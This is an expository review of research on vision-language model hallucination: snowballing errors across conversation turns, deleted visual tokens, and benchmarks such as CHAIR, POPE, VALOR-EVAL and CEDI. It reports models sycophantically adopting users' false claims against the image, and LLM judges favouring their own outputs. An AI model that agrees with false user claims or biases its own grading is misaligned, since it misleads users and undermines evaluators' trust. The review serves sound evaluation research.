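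The fifth question shows that a true statement can also cause errors once it no longer applies. GPT-4V answered this question correctly 77.2% of the time when it was asked alone. In the dialogue, it did so 53.0% of the time after answering the first question wrongly and 38.4% of the time after answering it correctly. For example, a model that correctly called the edited umbrella green would be wrong to repeat that answer about the original, while one that had mistakenly said "red" could repeat its answer and be right. The dialogue also contained two similar photographs by then, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from confusing the images rather than from the earlier text.

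### Six turns in MM-Snowball

Two-turn tests can't show whether an error keeps growing. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, built 4,992 dialogues of six turns each about real photographs. They listed true facts about each photograph and then made false versions by swapping an object for a similar one, changing an attribute or reversing a relation. Applied to the umbrella scene, the six turns could look like this:

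1. A basic question about what is in the image, such as "How many people are there?"
2. A question about an attribute or a position, such as "Which side of the woman is the dog on?"
3. A question with a false premise, such as "Why is the dog wearing a collar?"
4. A follow-up that uses a pronoun for the false detail, such as "What is written on it?"
5. A question that asks for an inference from the false detail, such as "Since it has a name on it, who owns the dog?"
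6. A request to look closely at the image again and answer from it.

The benchmark has two summary scores. The first, which Jiang and colleagues call the visual fading ratio, is the relative fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 5:

(accuracy at turn 1 − accuracy at turn 5) / accuracy at turn 1

For GPT-5, this is (67.95 − 49.35) / 67.95, or 27.4%. The second, the snowballing resistance score, is the share of dialogues in which the model is correct at turns 3, 4 and 5. The team tested 11 models on a random 2,000 of the dialogues. All figures are percentages:

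| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Relative fall | Correct at turns 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.3 | 27.0 | 32.8 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 46.9 | 93.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.1 | 21.5 | 14.7 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 49.8 | 84.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.7 | 34.0 | 51.5 | 13.9 | 5.1 | 72.1 | 91.8 | 1.2 |
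| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0 | 33.3 | 57.0 | 26.7 | 9.4 | 69.4 | 84.4 | 4.2 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 68.3 | 42.2 | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.4 | 75.7 | 84.8 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 | 83.0 | 3.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.8 | 36.5 | 43.1 | 24.6 | 17.6 | 72.2 | 68.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 | 27.4 | 23.3 |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 78.3 | 4.7 | 41.7 |
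| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 37.5 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 76.4 | −0.2 | 37.0 |

The models differ far more at turn 5 than at turn 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about half of its remaining accuracy at each step after the false premise, as we would expect if errors snowball. GPT-5 was wrong about half the time from turn 3 onwards but got no worse. Seed-1.6, a commercial model, and Kimi K2.5, an open one, answered about as well at turn 5 as at turn 1. Kimi K2.5 still got 35% of answers wrong at turn 5, however, so a relative fall in accuracy near zero doesn't mean a model is reliable.

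The second score shows that errors tend to occur in the same dialogues. If GPT-5's errors at turns 3, 4 and 5 were independent, it would get all three turns right in 12% of dialogues, but it did so in 23%. For Seed-1.6, the figures are 28% and 42%. An error at one turn may cause errors at the next, but some false details are probably also easier to spot than others.

It is unclear how far these errors come from the models' own mistakes. For every turn, the dataset stores a question, a correct answer and a hallucinated answer. Jiang and colleagues do not state, in the main text or the appendix, whether the conversation history at test time contained the model's own replies or one of the two stored answers. If it contained the hallucinated answers, MM-Snowball measures resistance to planted errors, as MMHalSnowball does. If it contained the models' replies, MM-Snowball measures how the models'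 own errors build up.

Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy was 57.0% at turn 3 and 26.7% at turn 4, so in at least 30% of dialogues it handled the false premise correctly and then failed on the follow-up. Those failures would be unsurprising if the history contained planted errors. But if the history contained the model's own replies, the model failed straight after a correct answer, and the user's repeated assumption is a more likely cause than an earlier error by the model.

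GPT-5 was one of the models tested, and it also graded the replies. Under the published grading prompt, it judges only whether a reply means the same as a reference text, although the appendix describes a judge that also receives the image and the dialogue. GPT-5's grades correlated strongly with those of three human experts (above 0.85), which makes a large bias unlikely. It could still have favoured replies phrased like its own, since a strong overall correlation doesn't rule out bias toward one model.

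### Whether the image is suppressed or the questions differ

Every model did much better at turn 6 than at turn 5. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model still has the visual evidence at turn 5, but that the false text in the history suppresses it. They call the visual evidence's gradual loss of influence "visual fading".

In models that use token insertion, the image tokens are almost certainly still available in later turns, since they stay in the cache unless something deletes them. It is harder to show that the model uses them less and less as the conversation goes on, because the kind of question changes from turn to turn.

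Accuracy falls sharply for every model from turn 1 to turn 2, before the main false premise appears. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the conversation history starting to interfere, but the turn 2 questions also cover finer details and positions, which are harder than the basic recognition tested in turn 1. Nine of the 11 models scored higher at turn 6 than at turn 1. Recovering lost evidence could bring a model back to its turn 1 score, but GPT-5 scored 10 points above that, which suggests that the turn 6 questions are also easier. The request to look again may also help by hinting that the earlier answers were wrong, since a model could then reverse its answer without using the image.

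Jiang and colleagues also removed turn 1 or turn 2 from the dialogues, and accuracy fell correspondingly earlier. They take this as evidence that the effect does not depend on a fixed position in the conversation. It also suggests that the questions matter more than the number of turns, because accuracy fell when the false premise arrived rather than after a certain amount of text. According to the appendix, some misleading premises also appear in turns 1 and 2, so turn 1 may not be a clean baseline.

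Researchers could make the comparison fairer by asking the same question, such as "Is the dog wearing a collar?", at the same turn after a true history and after a false one of equal length. They could also replace the photograph with a blank image just before turn 6. If the models still recovered, the recovery would more likely be due to the hint than to the photograph.

The MM-Snowball results don't include measurements from inside a model. *Visual Multi-Agent System* provides them for a related problem, in which several VLM agents pass text to each other and later agents amplify an early agent's hallucination. It analyzes the models by turn and layer and links the growing errors to falling attention to the image. As with single replies, attention can fall simply because there is more text, so this result supports the idea of fading but doesn't prove it.

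*To See or To Please* (2026) shows how easily such an interpretation can go too far. The paper reports that a model's internal vectors register a blank image at every layer. Earlier versions took this as a sign that models keep the relevant visual evidence but ignore it, and classed 75.9% of cases as "visual sycophancy". Those versions had counted every reply to a blank image as made up, including thousands of refusals. The corrected version puts the share at 28.1% and withdraws the claim about ignored evidence. Registering that an image is blank doesn't show that a model has kept a particular detail, such as the dog's bare neck.

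### When the user makes a false claim

Users can also introduce an error by stating it outright. Agreeing with the user against the evidence is called sycophancy, and Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested it on five newer commercial and open models. They used questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes, and kept only those that a model answered correctly without any pressure. The user then proposed a wrong answer, either together with the question or after the model's first answer. These are the average rates at which the models adopted it:

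| Model | Claim made with the question (%) | Claim made after the first answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0 | 23.6 |

In the second column, the history already included the model's own answer and reasoning. This seems to have protected Grok 4.2, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted the false detail more often than in the first column. A true statement in the history therefore doesn't reliably keep later replies true.

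Islam and colleagues tried five ways of making the claim. A plain statement of the wrong answer worked best, at 58% of the time on average when it came with the question. Stressing how sure the user was worked only 24% of the time, and appeals to authority and to what other people think fell in between. The plain statement still worked best when the researchers reworded the prompts. It is also the closest of the five to an ordinary false premise, which also presents the error as a fact.

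The highest rates came from yes-or-no questions about pathology images. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning gave way to the user in 95.7% of responses when the claim followed the model's first answer, and in 76.4% when the claim came with the question. These figures probably overstate how often the model abandoned an answer based on the image. The five models initially answered only 53% to 66% of the pathology questions correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the correct answers were therefore probably lucky guesses, and it is reasonable for a model to defer on a guess to a user who may know better.

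The researchers also tested whether the false reasoning caused the false answers. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly under all five kinds of claim, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and had it answer again with the user's claim and the image still present. Across the three models where this was possible, 79.2% of the wrong answers on mathematical figures became correct, but only 31.4% of those on pathology images. When an answer depends on several written steps, the text of those steps largely determines it, so a false mention of a collar could lead to a false mention of an owner. Correcting the reasoning helps much less when the answer depends on a single judgement about the image.

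### Errors from deleted visual tokens

A false detail can also persist because the system has deleted the part of the image that would correct it. To save memory, some systems delete most of the visual tokens at the first question and reuse the rest for the whole conversation. If the user starts by asking about the umbrella, the system may keep the umbrella's tokens and delete the dog's. When the user later asks "Is there an animal?", the model may say no, even if every earlier reply was true.

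In *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, Chen and colleagues separated this route from snowballing through text by filling the history with VisDial's reference answers instead of the model's own replies. They kept only the one-eighth of visual tokens that received the most attention at the first question. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, discarding the rest raised the average loss on the reference answer by 0.008 at turn 1 and by 0.289 at turn 10. At turn 10, the typical probability of each token in the reference answer therefore fell by about a quarter. The model's own mistakes can't explain why the damage grew, because the history contained none of them.

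The team also examined the replies in 14 dialogues that depended heavily on the image. In the most common failure, the system deleted tokens from the edges of the picture, and a reply late in the dialogue then said that something in the picture was not there.

Earlier text can make up for deleted image tokens, but only for details it mentions. In a test with 80 images, Chen and colleagues wrote an earlier reply that stated one fact about the image and omitted another, then blocked the model's access to the image. The model could still recover the stated fact, but it couldn't reliably recover the omitted one. Deletion is also risky after a false reply, because the false text stays in the conversation. If the model has wrongly said that a dog wears a collar, deleting the image tokens around the dog's neck removes the evidence that could correct the claim.

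Both routes can operate at once. *Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models with Prior-Corrected Token Reduction* gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 64 of its 576 visual tokens. The model described someone as "holding a baseball bat" that wasn't in the picture. In the next turn, it described the person as "swinging" the bat. As with the swapped street signs, either the missing tokens or the first reply could have caused the second error.

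Two more runs could separate the causes. In one, researchers would restore all the visual tokens before the second question but keep the false reply. In the other, they would delete the false reply without restoring the tokens. If the bat disappeared only in the first run, the missing tokens would be the main cause, and if it disappeared only in the second, the false reply would be. This matters to users because asking the model to look again, as in the last turn of MM-Snowball, can't bring back tokens that the system has deleted.

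## Scoring a reply against the image

In most of the snowballing tests, each question had one right answer, so researchers could count wrong answers. A free description is harder to score because the model can mention or leave out anything. MRR and NDCG don't help here because they measure how a model ranks a fixed list of candidate answers. Overlap scores such as CIDEr compare the model's wording with human captions, but a model's caption can share most of its words with those captions and still include an invented object.

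*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph of a woman on the phone. One model wrote that she was sitting on a bench, though there was no bench in the picture, and its caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr. Another wrote only that a woman was talking on a cell phone, and its caption scored 0.54. For three captioning models, the correlation between a caption's CIDEr score and the absence of invented objects was between 0.19 and 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

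Training a model to score higher on overlap can even increase hallucination. When researchers trained the captioning model TopDown to raise its CIDEr score directly, the score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of captions with an invented object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

### Counting invented objects

Rohrbach and colleagues proposed a score called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has two versions:

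per-object CHAIR = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

per-sentence CHAIR = sentences with an invented object / all sentences

Lower scores are better for both per-object and per-sentence CHAIR. Suppose the umbrella photograph contains a woman, an umbrella, a dog and pavement, and the model replies: "A woman with an umbrella stands next to a dog. The dog wears a collar and sits by a bench." Two of the five objects named, the collar and the bench, are not in the photograph, so per-object CHAIR is 2/5. One of the two sentences names a missing object, so per-sentence CHAIR is 1/2. The reply "There is a dog" scores 0 on both. So does "There is a black dog", whatever colour the dog is, because CHAIR checks only whether the named objects are in the image.

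The standard software would be more lenient with the longer reply. It recognises only the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO and their listed synonyms, such as "woman" for "person". The words it recognises include "bench" but not "collar" or "pavement", so it would count one invented object out of four and miss the collar.

In *VALOR-EVAL*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) checked how many invented objects CHAIR catches. They relabelled 20 COCO photographs by hand and subtracted a point for every false alarm. CHAIR scored 30% on LLaVA-1.5's captions, 11% on InstructBLIP's and 6% on GPT-4V's. A version that used a language model to find and match the objects scored 82% to 90%. These percentages could fit totals as small as 10, 9 and 17 invented objects respectively, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap is large.

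CHAIR also depends on the length of the reply. The captions in the 2018 study were single sentences of about nine words, so counting sentences and counting captions gave the same result. Later papers, such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), still call the second version "sentence-level" but count whole captions, which can be up to 512 tokens long. If each sentence had an independent 5% chance of containing an invented object, 5% of one-sentence captions and about 40% of ten-sentence captions would count as hallucinated.

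Small changes to the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked models for either "a short caption" or "a brief description" of an image. mPLUG-Owl's captions averaged 36 words with the first prompt and 99 with the second, and the share of captions with an invented object rose from 25% to 77%. LLaVA's per-object CHAIR was lower than MultiModal-GPT's with the first prompt but higher with the second. CHAIR scores are therefore comparable only when the prompts are the same and the replies are of similar length.

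### Yes-or-no questions about objects

Li and colleagues avoided the problem of caption length by asking about objects directly. Their benchmark, POPE, has three sets of 3,000 questions, such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Each set asks six questions about each of the same 500 COCO photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The sets differ only in their absent objects, which are random in the first set, common in the dataset in the second, and often seen with the objects in the image in the third (the adversarial set).

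The main score combines precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of present objects to which it answers "yes":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67 even if it never uses the image. Several early models came close to this. LLaVA answered "yes" to 95–99% of the questions and MultiModal-GPT to nearly all of them, and their F1 scores were between 0.67 and 0.69. The problem is clearer from their accuracy, which was only 50–54%. The share of "yes" answers also shows it.

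Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. When they worded the prompts four ways, LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7, while its per-object CHAIR ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%. But a model that almost always answers "yes" will have an F1 near 67 however the question is worded. The comparison would be more convincing with a model whose answers depended on the image.

POPE doesn't test attributes or relations, and it doesn't show what a model would write unprompted. But Li and colleagues found that models' yes-or-no answers usually matched their captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, and only five of them appeared in its captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303, and none appeared in its captions, but those captions averaged only about eight words in the CHAIR tests, which left little room to contradict its answers.

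### Wrong labels in POPE

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's labels, some of which are wrong. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people relabelled all 500 photographs. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labelled "no". In one photograph, a kite carried over someone's shoulder had been labelled as an umbrella. The ambiguous cases included a teddy bear labelled as a bear. RePOPE corrects the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions, which leaves about 2,700 questions in each set.

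The corrections changed the ranking of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. About 140 of the 1,500 "yes" labels were wrong, so models got credit on the original benchmark for saying "yes" to objects that weren't there. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions, fell from first to tenth in average F1. InternVL2.5-78B, which answered "yes" to 44%, rose from twelfth to second. All 17 models scored within about six points of each other on the corrected benchmark, so even small label errors could reorder them.

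These models were less biased towards "yes" than the early ones, but some were still biased towards "yes" or "no". The correct answer to half of the original adversarial questions is "yes", but InternVL2.5-26B-MPO answered "yes" to 65% of them and PaliGemma-3B to 41%.

Correcting the labels does not make the benchmark much harder. Many of the models recognised more than 90% of the present objects and rejected more than 90% of the absent ones. Neuhaus and Hein recommend also using benchmarks with absent objects that are harder to rule out, such as DASH-B.

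As models improve, label errors can make up a large share of their apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers from a single view of the image when it rates the answer as reliable. Of these answers, 234 were wrong by POPE's original labels. By RePOPE's labels, 137 of the 234 were right, 41 were ambiguous and 56 were clearly wrong. Label errors probably make up a smaller share of the apparent mistakes among answers the system rated as less reliable, since more of those would be real mistakes.

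### Faithfulness and coverage

CHAIR gives "There is a dog" a perfect score, although it leaves out most of the photograph. *VALOR-EVAL* therefore measures two things. GPT-4 extracts a list of features from the reply, such as objects or colours, and matches them to a list that people made for the image:

faithfulness = features in the reply that match the image / all features in the reply

coverage = annotated features that the reply mentions / all annotated features

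For objects, the reply with the collar and the bench scores 3/5 for faithfulness and 3/4 for coverage, while "There is a dog" scores 1 for faithfulness and 1/4 for coverage. When objects are the only features, faithfulness is 1 minus per-object CHAIR, but GPT-4, unlike CHAIR, is not limited to 80 kinds of object. It can also check colours, numbers, positions and relative sizes, so "a black dog" would lose points on colour. A vague match, such as "an animal" for the dog, counts towards faithfulness but not coverage.

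Qiu and colleagues tested ten models on 211 images, many of which showed an object without its usual companion. A ranking by faithfulness alone would have put Emu2 first, with an average of 75.0%, even though it described the least, with coverage of 8.1%. GPT-4V had the highest coverage, at 28.0%, but its faithfulness was only 54.6%.

Low coverage isn't necessarily a fault. The annotators also listed background objects, and few people would mention all of them. "Brown" is a complete answer to "What colour is it?", although it covers very little of the photograph. Coverage is more informative for a full description or a whole conversation than for a single answer.

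### A language model as judge

A language model can also judge the reply as a whole. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) does this in MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions of eight types, including questions about objects that aren't in the image. The judge was a version of GPT-4 that could not take images, so it rated each reply from 0 to 6 using the question, the names of objects in the image and an answer written by a person.

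This method can catch a wrong colour, a wrong relation or an accepted false premise, but only if the text given to the judge contains the relevant fact. If the user asks about the umbrella and the model wrongly adds that the dog has a collar, the text may not include what the judge needs to catch the error.

Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether replies from two models contained a hallucination. That figure is hard to interpret because the team chose questions on which one of the models, LLaVA-13B, hallucinated. A judge that marked every reply as hallucinated would also have agreed with people about most of LLaVA's replies.

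They also warn that short or evasive replies can score well. Zhao and colleagues found a possible case of this when they tested a method that changes how LLaVA-1.5 selects words. The method scored 3.55 on MMHal-Bench, against 1.69 for the next best method, OPERA. It did slightly worse than OPERA on CHAIR, where 14.8% of the objects it mentioned were invented (14.5% for OPERA) and 53.0% of its captions contained an invented object (50.5% for OPERA). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge may have given higher scores to their method's replies because they were cautious, and note that the benchmark has only 96 questions and one judge. A large gain on MMHal-Bench therefore needs support from another score.

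Judges can also favour their own output. This bias is hard to measure because a model may rate its own captions highly simply because they are good. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 photographs, then score one another's captions and their own. They put the average scores in a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. They standardised each column to remove differences in how strict the judges were, then each row to remove differences in caption quality. If a model's score for itself was still above average, it had rated its own captions more favourably than the other judges had.

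All 12 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored their own captions higher than the average judge did. The effect was strongest for InternVL2.5-8B, at 3.02 out of a possible maximum of about 3.3 with 12 judges. These values are relative to the spread among judges, so they don't show how many points the bias adds. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average of 0.80 out of 1, while GPT-4o gave them 0.69.

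Some models also favoured others from the same family, as LLaVA-1.5 did with other LLaVA models. This bias is a risk when a developer uses one of its models to grade another. Combining several judges reduced it.

Koyama and colleagues compared the judges with each other, so their method can't detect a preference that all the judges share. For text-only judges, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead subtracts a separate reference judgement from the score a model gives itself. This can reveal a shared preference, provided the reference judgement doesn't have the same bias.

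A judge that is given the image may still not use it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links judges' overreliance on text to giving too much weight to how informative a reply is. Such a judge might prefer the reply with the invented collar and bench over "There is a dog", which is the opposite of the leniency towards short replies on MMHal-Bench.

### Scene-graph edit distance

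*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* introduces CEDI, a test that questions models in conversation and scores their replies with scene graphs. A language model turns the replies into a graph Ĝ, which the researchers compare with an annotated graph of the image, G*. The graph edit distance (GED) is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other:

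GED(Ĝ, G*) = min Σ c(e), over all sequences of edits that turn Ĝ into G*

Each edit e adds, removes or replaces part of the graph, and c(e) is its cost. Edits add what the reply left out and remove what it invented. Both kinds of error raise the distance, so a model can't get a good score just by saying little.

In the umbrella scene, suppose G* contains the four objects and one attribute, the dog's brown colour. Each addition or removal adds 1 to the distance, and a replacement adds 2, the same as removing one item and adding another. Correcting the reply with the collar and the bench takes two removals and two additions, the pavement and the colour brown, so its distance is 4. "There is a dog" also has a distance of 4, because it leaves out three objects and the colour.

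Since the same distance can come from invention or silence, the researchers also define a version that counts only inventions. With G∩ as the part that the two graphs share, it is

GED_hal = GED(G∩, Ĝ)

These are the scores for four possible replies, using the complete list of objects instead of COCO's 80 kinds:

| Reply | Per-object CHAIR | Object coverage | GED | GED_hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
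| Woman, umbrella, dog, collar and bench | 2/5 | 3/4 | 4 | 2 |
| "There is a dog" | 0 | 1/4 | 4 | 0 |
| "There is a brown dog" | 0 | 1/4 | 3 | 0 |
| "There is a black dog" | 0 | 1/4 | 5 | 1 |

Only the graph scores distinguish the brown dog from the black one, but they are accurate only if both graphs are. If the annotators had left out the pavement, a reply that mentioned it would count as an invention. In a check of 50 replies, the language model extracted 231 facts, of which 210 were correct, and missed another 29.

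The graph scores were also consistent. Over three runs on the same replies, GED varied by about 0.4% of its average, compared with 6% for MMHal. A consistent score can still be wrong, so the researchers also compared the scores with human judgements.

### Agreement with people

Crowdworkers marked the phrases in models' replies that conflicted with the image. The researchers then calculated how well each automatic score correlated with the number of marked errors, using 50 images per model:

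| Score | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-object CHAIR | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.04 | −0.29 |
| Number of objects CHAIR counts as invented | −0.24 | 0.06 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| MMHal | 0.33 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| GED_hal | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

GED_hal was the only score with a positive correlation for all four models, but even its best result is weak. A correlation of 0.33 means the score accounts for about 11% of the variation in the number of errors people found, and 0.22 means about 5%. With only 50 images, a correlation of 0.22 could easily arise by chance. GED_hal's lead over MMHal is also uncertain, and MMHal did better on Qwen3-VL, the newest of the four models.

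Per-object CHAIR correlated negatively with people's error counts for three of the four models. One reason is that CHAIR divides the number of invented objects by the number of objects mentioned, while people counted every error. A reply with 2 invented objects out of 4 has a CHAIR of 50%, and one with 5 out of 20 has a CHAIR of 25%, although people would count more errors in the second. Using the number of invented objects instead raised the correlation for LLaVA-1.5 from 0.04 to 0.32.

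That change didn't help much for Qwen3-VL, where the correlation was still −0.24. CHAIR also misses wrong attributes and relations, which made up 35% of the errors people marked. Missing these errors would weaken the correlation but wouldn't by itself make it negative. The number of labelled objects might make it negative. In a crowded photograph, a model may say more and make more mistakes, but more of the objects it names will match a label, so CHAIR may count fewer as invented.

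MMHal rates the severity of a reply's errors, not their number, so one serious error and five small ones could get the same rating. GED_hal has an advantage here because it is a total, like the human count. Both totals tend to grow as a model writes more, so some of GED_hal's agreement with people may come from length alone. Researchers could check this by testing how well word count predicts the human count.

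Qiu and colleagues found much closer agreement, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between VALOR-EVAL and human evaluation, but only for InstructBLIP and on separate tests of objects, attributes and relations. Matching a reply to a prepared list of features is easier than finding every error in a long conversation. The CEDI comparison with people did not include VALOR-EVAL, so it is unclear how well it would have done on the same replies.

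Rohrbach and colleagues tested CHAIR against people's preferences. Workers rated five captions for each of 500 images. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.28 with their ratings, and adding per-object CHAIR raised it to 0.32. CHAIR therefore added a little useful information for short captions.

These correlations all compare individual images or captions. An average over thousands of replies could still rank models correctly, because random scoring errors would mostly cancel. But averaging would not remove systematic errors, so a model that writes longer replies could still look worse on CHAIR however many images the test included.

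## Testing a model through a conversation

In a yes-or-no benchmark such as POPE, every model gets the same questions, whatever it answers. If a model invents a collar for the dog in the umbrella photograph, the tester can't follow up by asking what is written on it, so the test can't show whether the model would withdraw the claim or invent a name as well. A fixed list also can't focus on a particular model's weaknesses, such as misjudging colours or accepting false premises.

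*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* introduces CEDI, a test that uses an interview instead of a list of questions. An examiner decides what to ask, and CEDI separately scores the transcript afterwards using scene graphs.

### An examiner with a scene graph

The examiner is a language model, GPT-4o by default, that works from an annotated scene graph of the image. It first invents a situation and a goal for the user. For the umbrella photograph, the user might have come across the dog and want to find its owner. The examiner then selects the part of the graph relevant to this goal, such as the dog, the woman and the relation "beside". At each turn, it either picks an object from this part at random or follows up on the previous one.

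It chooses among four types of question, taking into account the conversation so far and the types it has already used:

| Type | What the question does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Asks about something in the graph | "What colour is the dog?" |
| Follow-up | Checks or challenges an earlier reply | "You said it's brown. Are you sure it isn't black?" |
| Adversarial | Asks whether something plausible but absent is there | "Is the dog wearing a collar?" |
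| Unanswerable | Takes something absent for granted | "What is written on the dog's collar?" |

The graph records what is in the image, so the examiner can plan questions with known answers, although gaps in the annotations can make some of those answers wrong.

The examiner can run several scenarios for one image, each with its own goal and its own part of the graph. In the three models tested, using two scenarios and then five instead of one raised both coverage and measured hallucination. Removing the scenarios lowered both.

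The researchers also asked people to rank conversations by how closely they resembled real use of an AI assistant. CEDI's conversations ranked above both caption requests and POPE questions, but only the difference from POPE was statistically significant.

### Errors per conversation and per sentence

To compare examiners, the researchers counted the errors that human annotators marked in conversations with CEDI, in captions, and in conversations with a simpler "prompt-only" examiner. The prompt-only examiner imitated sample conversations instead of following CEDI's procedure. One of the three models tested was LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA, a method meant to reduce hallucination.

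| Model | Examiner | Errors per transcript | Sentences with an error (%) | Errors per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | Caption | 1.44 | 15.0 | 2.23 |
| InternVL3-8B | Prompt-only | 2.20 | 6.4 | 0.69 |
| InternVL3-8B | CEDI | 6.78 | 26.6 | 2.72 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Caption | 1.60 | 18.3 | 2.80 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Prompt-only | 7.44 | 16.6 | 1.81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CEDI | 9.60 | 38.3 | 4.82 |
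| LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA | Caption | 2.48 | 44.7 | 4.61 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA | Prompt-only | 7.92 | 40.6 | 4.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA | CEDI | 8.52 | 48.9 | 5.86 |

Counting errors per transcript exaggerates the difference between CEDI and captions, because a longer text has more room for errors. InternVL3-8B made 4.7 times as many errors under CEDI as in its captions, but the figures imply that its CEDI transcripts were also about four times as long. The share of sentences with an error was 1.8 times as high, and errors per 1,000 characters were only 1.2 times as high.

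The examiner's questions matter a great deal, since a long conversation alone doesn't produce this many errors. InternVL3-8B wrote about 24 sentences per transcript with each of the two examiners, but it made three times as many errors with CEDI as with the prompt-only examiner. With the prompt-only examiner, its sentences were even less likely to contain an error than the sentences in its captions.

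The researchers also turned claims from the CEDI transcripts into yes-or-no questions and put them to the same model outside the conversation. InternVL3-8B was right about 61.7% of these facts when asked directly and 58.5% in the conversation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped further, from 66.9% to 58.4%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 67.9% to 67.4%. For GPT-4o at least, the difficulty seems to have come from the facts rather than the conversation.

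Invented objects made up 62% of the errors that the annotators marked. For example, when the examiner asked about the colour of a cat on a desk, LLaVA-1.5-7B replied that it was black, although there was no cat. Wrong attributes made up 20% and often came after follow-up questions. In one case, a sign banned parking from 8 am to 2 pm, but the examiner suggested that the hours were 7 am to 7 pm. Qwen3-VL-8B replied that it had double-checked and that the examiner was right. Wrong relations made up 15%, such as a reply that placed a telephone on a stack of papers when it stood directly on the desk.

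Ordinary users would see different error rates, because the examiner looks for failures and two of its four question types are about things that aren't in the picture. The rate may be far lower for someone who asks only about the dog's colour and higher for someone who often misremembers a picture.

### History, question types and model size

To test the effect of history, the researchers ran CEDI on five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The models received the whole conversation at every turn in one condition and each question alone in the other. For each turn, the researchers measured the share of mentioned objects that did not match the annotations. With history, this share started near 26%, rose to between 30% and 32% within the first third of the conversation, and stayed around 30%. Without history, it was between 21% and 25% after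 the opening turns.

The researchers suggest that attention to the image may weaken as the dialogue goes on. If that were the main cause, the rate would probably have kept rising, but it levelled off early. Repetition could explain part of the increase. If a model describes a nonexistent collar at turn 2 and mentions it again at turns 3 and 4, all three turns count as errors, although only the first is new. Coverage also fell by 5.7 percentage points with history, which is consistent with the model repeating itself.

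Unanswerable questions had the highest error rate per turn. They were less common than the other types, however, so most of the turns with an error came from regular, follow-up and adversarial questions. The researchers then removed the adversarial and unanswerable questions and averaged the results for three open models:

| Examiner | Invented objects by CHAIR (%) | Invented objects by VALOR-EVAL (%) | Objects covered (%) |
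|---|---|---|---|
| CEDI | 48.6 | 22.2 | 52.7 |
| CEDI with only regular and follow-up questions | 45.2 | 24.3 | 56.7 |
| Prompt-only | 44.4 | 16.7 | 38.4 |
| Caption | 29.1 | 9.8 | 26.7 |

Most of the difference between CEDI and captions remained without the trick questions. Asking about more of the image seems to be enough to reveal many errors, since a model writing a caption can leave out uncertain details. CHAIR and VALOR-EVAL percentages differ by a factor of two on the same transcripts, so comparing examiners is safer than relying on either percentage alone.

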